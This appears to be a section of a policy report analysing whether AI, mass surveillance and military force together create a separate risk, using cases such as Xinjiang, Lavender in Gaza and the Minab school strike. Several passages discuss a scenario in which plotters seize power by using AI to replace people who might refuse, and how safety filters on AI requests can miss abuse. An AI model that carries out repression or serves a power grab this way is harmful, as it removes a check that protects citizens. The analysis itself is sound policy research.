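| Study | Surveillance or AI | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues, China | Police cameras and face recognition | Police hiring, which they treat as a result of AI | Unrest reported in the news |
| Beraja and colleagues, exports | International AI deals | Arms imports, studied separately | Quality of elections, change of regime |
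| Frantz and colleagues | Experts' ratings, mostly of censorship | Torture and imprisonment | Protest, survival of the regime |
| Gohdes, Syria | Internet access | Killings by the government | Whether killings were targeted |

None of the studies counts the people whom a system wrongly flagged. The protest counts also don't show whether people stayed home because they had no complaint or because they were afraid of the cameras.

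Sania and colleagues' case studies followed each of their six systems through ten stages, from the reason for building it to its current use. They chose systems that credibly used AI, did surveillance or predictive policing, came from different kinds of political regime, and had enough public documentation in English. They had expected the features that enable abuse to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern.

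The choice of cases limits that finding. English-language documentation is most plentiful for systems that journalists or campaigners have already criticised. The comparison also includes no systems that turned out to be harmless. If an ordinary parking database also combines records from several agencies, combining records isn't enough to explain why the other systems were dangerous. Only one of the six, Israel's Lavender, was a military system, and there are unconfirmed claims that the army no longer uses it.

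A statistical study of compounding would need to compare places that had all three parts with places that had only one or none. Let H be the average harm in a district, such as wrongful detentions a month. The harm beyond the sum of the separate effects is

H(all three) − H(data only) − H(AI only) − H(force only) + 2 × H(none).

Suppose that districts with no extra data, no AI and no extra force have 20 wrongful detentions a month. Districts with only extra data have 22, those with only AI have 21, and those with only extra force have 30. These increases of 2, 1 and 10 total 13. If districts with all three have 70, the increase is 50, which is 37 more than the separate increases combined.

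Few places would fit the middle three groups. Chinese police bought cameras and AI in the same quarter, and autocracies imported AI and arms in the same years. Even with districts divided equally among the five groups, researchers would need about ten times as many as they would to estimate the effect of one purchase with the same precision. The districts would also have to differ for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as a delayed delivery or an export ban.

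Researchers could also study what happens when someone removes one part of the combination, as when Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit and the Pentagon removed Claude. They could compare how many targets each military chose before and after, how long officers spent on each target, and how many targets turned out to be wrong. Neither comparison would fully isolate the effect of the removal, because the Israeli unit had reportedly backed up its data and the Pentagon was replacing Claude with other models.

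Such a comparison would need the data behind each flag, the officer's decision, a later check of who the person was, and a sample of people the software did not flag. The militaries hold these records. The US Senate committee's defence bill would require targeting records that supply part of this, but an outside researcher with a security clearance would still have to do the comparison.

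## Is the combination a separate risk? The cases compared and the arguments tested

China, Israel, Ukraine, Russia and the United States have each combined at least two of AI, mass surveillance and armed force. In the scenario where a small group seizes power, the group combines all three.

| Case | Parts joined | What AI added | Who could see the whole chain | What stopped or corrected it | Evidence |
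|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Population data, police, camps | Face recognition; simple rules apparently picked the names | A party committee that also gave the orders | Nothing inside China | Strong on the detentions, weak on AI's share |
| Gaza | Intercepted calls, phone tracking, airstrikes | Long lists of targets, produced quickly | The Israeli military | Microsoft cut off some services after press reports | Strong that the tools exist, weaker on how officers used them |
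| Ukraine | Civilian reports, drone video, strikes | Detection of equipment, guidance for jammed drones | The army and defence ministry | Parliament votes on martial law, but the data has no time limit | Fairly good on speed, poor on mistakes |
| Russia | City cameras, draft register, police | Face search | State security agencies | Patchy enforcement; a court rejected a challenge | Good on single detentions, poor on scale |
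| United States | Tax, health and purchased data, immigration raids, some soldiers | Face matching on the street | Nobody outside the executive branch | Courts blocked some data sharing and ruled against some deployments | Strong on each part, weak on any link between databases and soldiers |
| Seizure of power | All three | Replacement of people who might refuse | The plotters | Strikes, rivals, or AI that refuses | Past coups, and assumptions about future AI |

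Gaza comes closest to a case of AI, mass surveillance and military force doing harm together. In Ukraine, the best-documented effect of combining them is a benefit, because gunners who share a map with drone crews open fire sooner on an invading army. In Xinjiang and Moscow, police used most of the force. There is no public sign in any of the five countries that a body outside the government ever traced a surveillance record from its collection to the use of force.

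### Courts, newspapers and suppliers

Courts were most effective in the United States, where a specific law protected tax records and judges could see that the tax authority had broken it. A Moscow court rejected a challenge to the city's cameras, and in Xinjiang the committee that ran the surveillance platform also oversaw the courts. Even American judges sometimes ruled too late to have much effect, as they did on the deployment of troops in Los Angeles.

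A court also needs somebody to bring a case, and that person first has to find out what happened. Journalists and leakers supplied most of what outsiders know about the Xinjiang platform, Lavender and the Israeli call archive. But publicity had very different effects. Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli unit's service seven weeks after the Guardian's article, while the Xinjiang platform was still expanding six years after the China Cables were published. Microsoft had employees, investors and foreign regulators to worry about, whereas the company that built the Xinjiang platform belongs to the state that uses it.

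A supplier's refusal has little effect once the customer finds another supplier, as the Pentagon did after its break with Anthropic. Toh and Mullins argue that the US military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to oversee the models and data pipelines that guide its operations. The company understands the model better but can't see what officers ask it, and the officers don't know how the model reached its answer.

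### When the parts add up to more than their sum

Two systems that do the same job usually achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose cameras alone would find 60 of 100 fugitives, and phone tracking alone would also find 60. If their failures are unrelated, the two together would find about 84, because about 36 people would be found by both. Systems that do successive jobs can achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, because a list of suspects does little harm until someone can act on it. The argument that combining AI, surveillance and force creates a separate risk therefore depends on their doing successive jobs.

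The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common formula from national-security planning:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

It argues that AI may raise all three factors at once, by giving attackers more ability, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. Suppose the risk is the product of the three factors, each factor starts at 1, and AI raises each by half. Raising one factor alone adds 0.5 to the risk, so the three separate increases total 1.5. Raising all three together gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4, an increase of about 2.4.

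But this result depends on multiplying the factors. A formula that added them would show no compounding. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that different routes to catastrophe can interact, but they warn against turning that into one universal equation. Only evidence about a particular chain can show whether its parts multiply.

Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* makes the stronger claim that some military AI can't exist without mass surveillance. A system that looks for abnormal behaviour has to learn what is normal, which requires watching everyone. This argument fits Lavender well, since it reportedly scored almost the whole population of Gaza, but it fits Delta poorly, because software can learn to recognise a howitzer without anyone's phone records. Banning surveillance would therefore severely impair some targeting systems but not others.

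### What overseers miss, and how secrecy spreads

Privacy regulators, military lawyers and AI auditors each see only part of the process. Insiders have sometimes filled the gap by recognising what their work was for and telling someone. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal blog post by an OpenAI researcher, explains how automation could end that. If AI agents replaced the staff of the US tax authority and its leaders ordered audits of their political enemies, even a law-following agent might see only an ordinary file, whereas a human auditor might notice that everyone she audited that month had donated to the opposition.

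Secrecy makes the missing view harder to recover. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) points out that national-security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and the least transparent to the public. That secrecy is the first black box, and AI that is hard to understand adds a second inside it. When civilian records enter a military system, their use can become secret too. A regulator who could normally read the border police's access logs may be unable to learn what an intelligence service did with its copy of the records. The OpenAI researcher notes that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach without the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor.

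Xinjiang is a counterexample, because the authorities kept that system almost completely secret even though there is little sign of military use. A government that controls the press can keep such a system secret without an army's classification rules. The spread of secrecy matters more in democracies, where police work is normally open to courts and reporters but intelligence work often isn't.

### Who was responsible for Minab?

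A Tomahawk missile hit the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Military investigators concluded provisionally that the United States was responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the dead at 175 or more, most of them children, while Amnesty International counted 156. The strike relied on outdated targeting data, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls a failure to take all feasible precautions.

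Investigators did not at first fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the data, although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026)). Nobody has established whether AI contributed.

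Different people stored the old data, sent it on and approved the strike, and each could blame the others. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it.

Thompson did not think this excuses everyone. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017), he holds a person responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because it would excuse every official and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is no excuse either if a competent official should have expected that kind of mistake. If CNN's sources are right, whoever dismissed the warnings can't claim ignorance, so the people responsible for what happened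 at Minab may be few enough to name.

He concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members can, between them, fairly be blamed for. He proposes appointing people in advance to find and correct faults in how the organisation works. They would have to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most are usually insiders.

When AI contributes to a military decision, nobody can punish it for its part. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), an article on autonomous weapon systems, argues that accountability has to cover the whole system because mistakes will probably come from a series of linked human and machine errors. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* adds that blame may be harder to divide when a person and a machine make a decision together than when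 a commander chooses to release a fully autonomous weapon. If so, the weapons treaty under discussion in Geneva leaves out the harder problem of joint decisions.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap in responsibility comes from an institution's choice or negligence, not from AI. A US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another still answers for it, and a commander who relies on software should answer for that too. This is persuasive within one chain of command, but less so across several. When the tax authority passes an address to an immigration officer and a soldier guards the door, the lowest official with authority over all three is the president.

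### Accidents that nobody planned

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal-accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties he thought dangerous. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways operators neither expect nor quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects the others and leaves little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

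In 1980, for example, an oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine underneath it, and the lake drained within seven hours. The canal connecting the lake to the Gulf of Mexico ran backwards and formed a waterfall 150 feet high. Nobody died. According to an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, the operators had understood none of the links between the rig, the lake and the mine, and each blamed the others afterwards.

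Data fusion adds complexity because a record made for one purpose can trigger an action elsewhere, and automation tightens the coupling between the two. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how a software fault in 2007 made eight F-22 fighters lose navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. Israel's phone-based count of civilians in Gaza could go wrong in this way, because Israel had also cut the power that kept the phones on. Nobody has traced a particular strike to that error.

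Adding safeguards can contribute to accidents. Perrow notes in *Normal Accidents* that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

Dulac and his colleagues still find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considered only redundancy (adding backups) as a way to make a system safer. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. A government could similarly keep databases separate or require a delay between flagging someone and detaining them. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), however, centralising a system makes it less complex but more tightly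 coupled, and decentralising it does the reverse. A single platform like Maven may be easier to understand than eight or nine separate systems, but one bad record can travel through it faster.

Normal-accident theory explains little of the harm documented so far. Officials in Xinjiang interned people because they had orders to, and according to CNN, people at Minab saw the warning and carried on. Mistakes that nobody can foresee may become a bigger problem as armed forces link more systems and leave less time between them.

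### Would good rules for each part be enough?

The tax case is the best evidence that they would. Congress wrote a law about one type of record, and half a century later judges used it to stop the bulk sharing of addresses. In Gaza, strict limits on civilian deaths would probably have saved more lives than any rule about combining technologies.

But the tax law worked because it governs a connection between agencies, limiting when the tax authority may give an address to another agency. Without such a rule, every step can be lawful even when a court would not have approved the result, as with the purchased location data that revealed where Anna had been. Good rules for each part would have to cover how that part connects to others, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call those rules.

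The OpenAI researcher gives another reason to hope that separate safeguards can work. Mass surveillance requires so many requests that even an imperfect filter should notice some of them. If a filter catches 1% of improper requests, and each request has the same independent chance of being caught, the chance that it misses 1,000 in a row is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%.

A wrongful strike may need only one request, and the same filter would miss that request 99% of the time. A safeguard that is good enough for surveillance can therefore be nearly useless once the results go to a weapon. Even for surveillance, the safeguard only works if someone who receives the alert is willing to act on it.

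### Do political institutions decide the outcome?

Police in Britain and Russia both use face recognition, but only the Russian police are known to use it to find men for the army. The difference lies in the courts, the laws and the war. Xinjiang's officials had begun sending people to camps before the database was running. On this view, which is close to what *Converging Risks* calls the "normal technology" perspective, AI is a powerful tool that institutions can manage if they prepare for it, and the sensible response to abuse is to strengthen them.

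This explains the differences between countries better than any account of the software does, but it is less convincing about changes within one country over time. Institutions depend on people to carry out their decisions, and if AI replaces those people, a court order may lose some of its force. Databases can also outlast the government that built them. While American agencies kept their records separate, a president who wanted to misuse them would first have had to link them. A president who inherits linked records can skip that step, so good institutions that might prevent the abuse would have less time to do so.

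### Is the category too broad?

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should stop criticising or regulating "AI" as such, even within the armed forces. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar, maritime and social-media data, while Clearview matches faces against photographs it has copied from the internet. An objection to copying people's photographs without their consent applies to Clearview but has no bearing on whether a radar classifier is safe. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly says that different military uses call for different responses.

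If a single term for all military AI is too broad, one that also covers surveillance and policing is worse. A law against "combining AI, surveillance and force" could cover a navigation app in a police car. The claim that the combination is a separate risk is also hard to disprove if its supporters can attribute any harm to the combination and treat any lack of harm as a sign of secrecy.

A narrower claim, that a particular connection between systems adds harm of its own, avoids most of these problems. Lawmakers could regulate one connection, such as the use of purchased location data to choose whom to detain. Researchers could then compare places with and without it, and the claim would fail if the joint harm were no larger than the sum of the separate harms. Wood and his co-authors would be wrong to object to this claim, and probably wouldn't. They focus on individual systems to save space,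 and say that whether a use is acceptable usually depends more on its context than on the system. That context includes what the system is connected to.

### Accuracy and records

Integration could also make force more accurate. Belfer Center researchers describe systems that detect passing civilians or protective symbols on humanitarian sites and can then pause an attack. These systems work only if their sensors are connected to the people or machines about to fire.

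Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are more than two years old and current models may do better, but outsiders can't know unless the Pentagon publishes new tests. Accuracy can also fall without any fault in the software. Filler gives the example of an algorithm that learns to recognise hostile behaviour in cities and then flags ordinary life in the countryside.

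He is more optimistic about records. People under fire forget and misremember things, whereas a system can log what information an officer had and what options they rejected. An investigator would find this log more useful than a tired officer's memory. But he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision, from accountability, which requires someone to answer for it.

The Minab strike illustrates both sides. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform warned officials that the data was old, as supporters of integration promise, but the officials ignored the warning. Still, the alerts gave the sources something specific to describe, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to call the strike an unforeseeable mistake. Whether anyone is held accountable depends on the people who hold the records, and they had not released their findings by the summer.

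### Does restraint help a democracy's rivals?

Amodei believes that a country with powerful AI could have the same advantage over one three years behind that Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen. If he is even partly right, a democracy that holds back might lose the ability to defend its citizens' rights. Filler adds the moral argument that a commander who chooses a slower and less discriminating human process when a more precise AI system is available accepts avoidable harm.

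The argument is strong for air defence, Delta and drones that resist jamming, but weak for most domestic surveillance. Requiring a warrant before an American agency buys Americans' location data would not slow the military's use of missiles. Amodei himself treats the two as separable. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, drones and intelligence, and he would require its members to reject AI-powered repression at home.

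Some restraints do take time in a war, such as checking old intelligence before a strike. But speed is also risky. Filler, who takes competition with China seriously, warns that the push for speed leads armed forces to use systems before they understand their limits. At Minab, officials reportedly skipped the intelligence check to save time, and the strike destroyed a school, with no apparent advantage gained over Iran or China.

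### Four tests

Four questions help separate the effects of the combination from what its parts, or the people in charge, would have done anyway. The answers are mixed, and several are judgements because nobody has measured the joint effects.

| Case | Was the joint effect larger than the parts'? | Was there a harm no single overseer could have seen? | Would fixing one part have prevented it? | Would the same institutions have done it without AI? |
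|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Probably, for data and police; not shown for AI | No | Ending internment, yes; deleting the database, perhaps not | Largely yes |
| Gaza | Probably, for strikes on people at home | For outside bodies, yes; for the army, no | Stricter rules would have prevented much of it | Bombing, yes; choosing so many individuals, probably not |
| Ukraine | Yes for speed, unknown for harm | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, more slowly |
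| Russia | Probably, on a small scale | No | Sometimes | Conscription, yes; finding men in a metro crowd, probably not |
| United States | Plausible for data and raids, not shown for soldiers | Possible, not shown | For tax addresses, yes | Mostly yes |
| Seizure of power | Yes, if people would refuse independently | Probably | It would lower the plotters' chances | Sometimes, as past coups show |

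On the first test, the evidence is strongest for the combination of surveillance and force, and less certain for AI's contribution. Moscow police detain a man because a register lists him as a draft dodger, but they could not find him on a station platform without a camera that recognises him. In Gaza, the strikes on people at home depended on both phone tracking and permissive rules. AI made the list of targets longer, but it is not known how many extra strikes followed.

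The second test gives the weakest support for a separate category. Outside overseers clearly see only part of each chain, but no harm in the five countries has been confirmed to result from this alone. Xinjiang's party committee and Israel's army could have seen the whole process and chose to continue. In the United States, one court heard the case about the tax addresses and another heard the case about the soldiers. They could have missed a link between the two, but nobody has shown that there was one.

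A "yes" on the third test is what compounding would predict, because if a harm requires every part of a chain, removing any one part prevents it. It shows that a government may not need a new law for the whole chain if it can reliably control one link. In the earlier example of a plot that needs 40 people, automating all the roles gave the plotters an 86% chance that nobody would refuse. If the 20 people who command the troops stay human while AI takes over the watching and planning, that chance falls to 0.95 to the power of 22, or about 32%. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one route to a catastrophe leaves the others open. The Israeli unit had reportedly already copied its data when Microsoft cut it off.

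The fourth test gives the strongest reason not to blame AI. Xinjiang's authorities used visiting officials and simple rules, the US tax authority accepted false postcodes without any machine learning, and Russia drafted soldiers long before it had surveillance cameras. AI seems to have mattered most where the state wanted to pick out thousands of individuals quickly, and even there the state might have used violence without it. In Syria, Gohdes found that killing was less targeted where the government had cut off the internet. Without Lavender, an army might have bombed fewer family homes, or it might have bombed whole districts.
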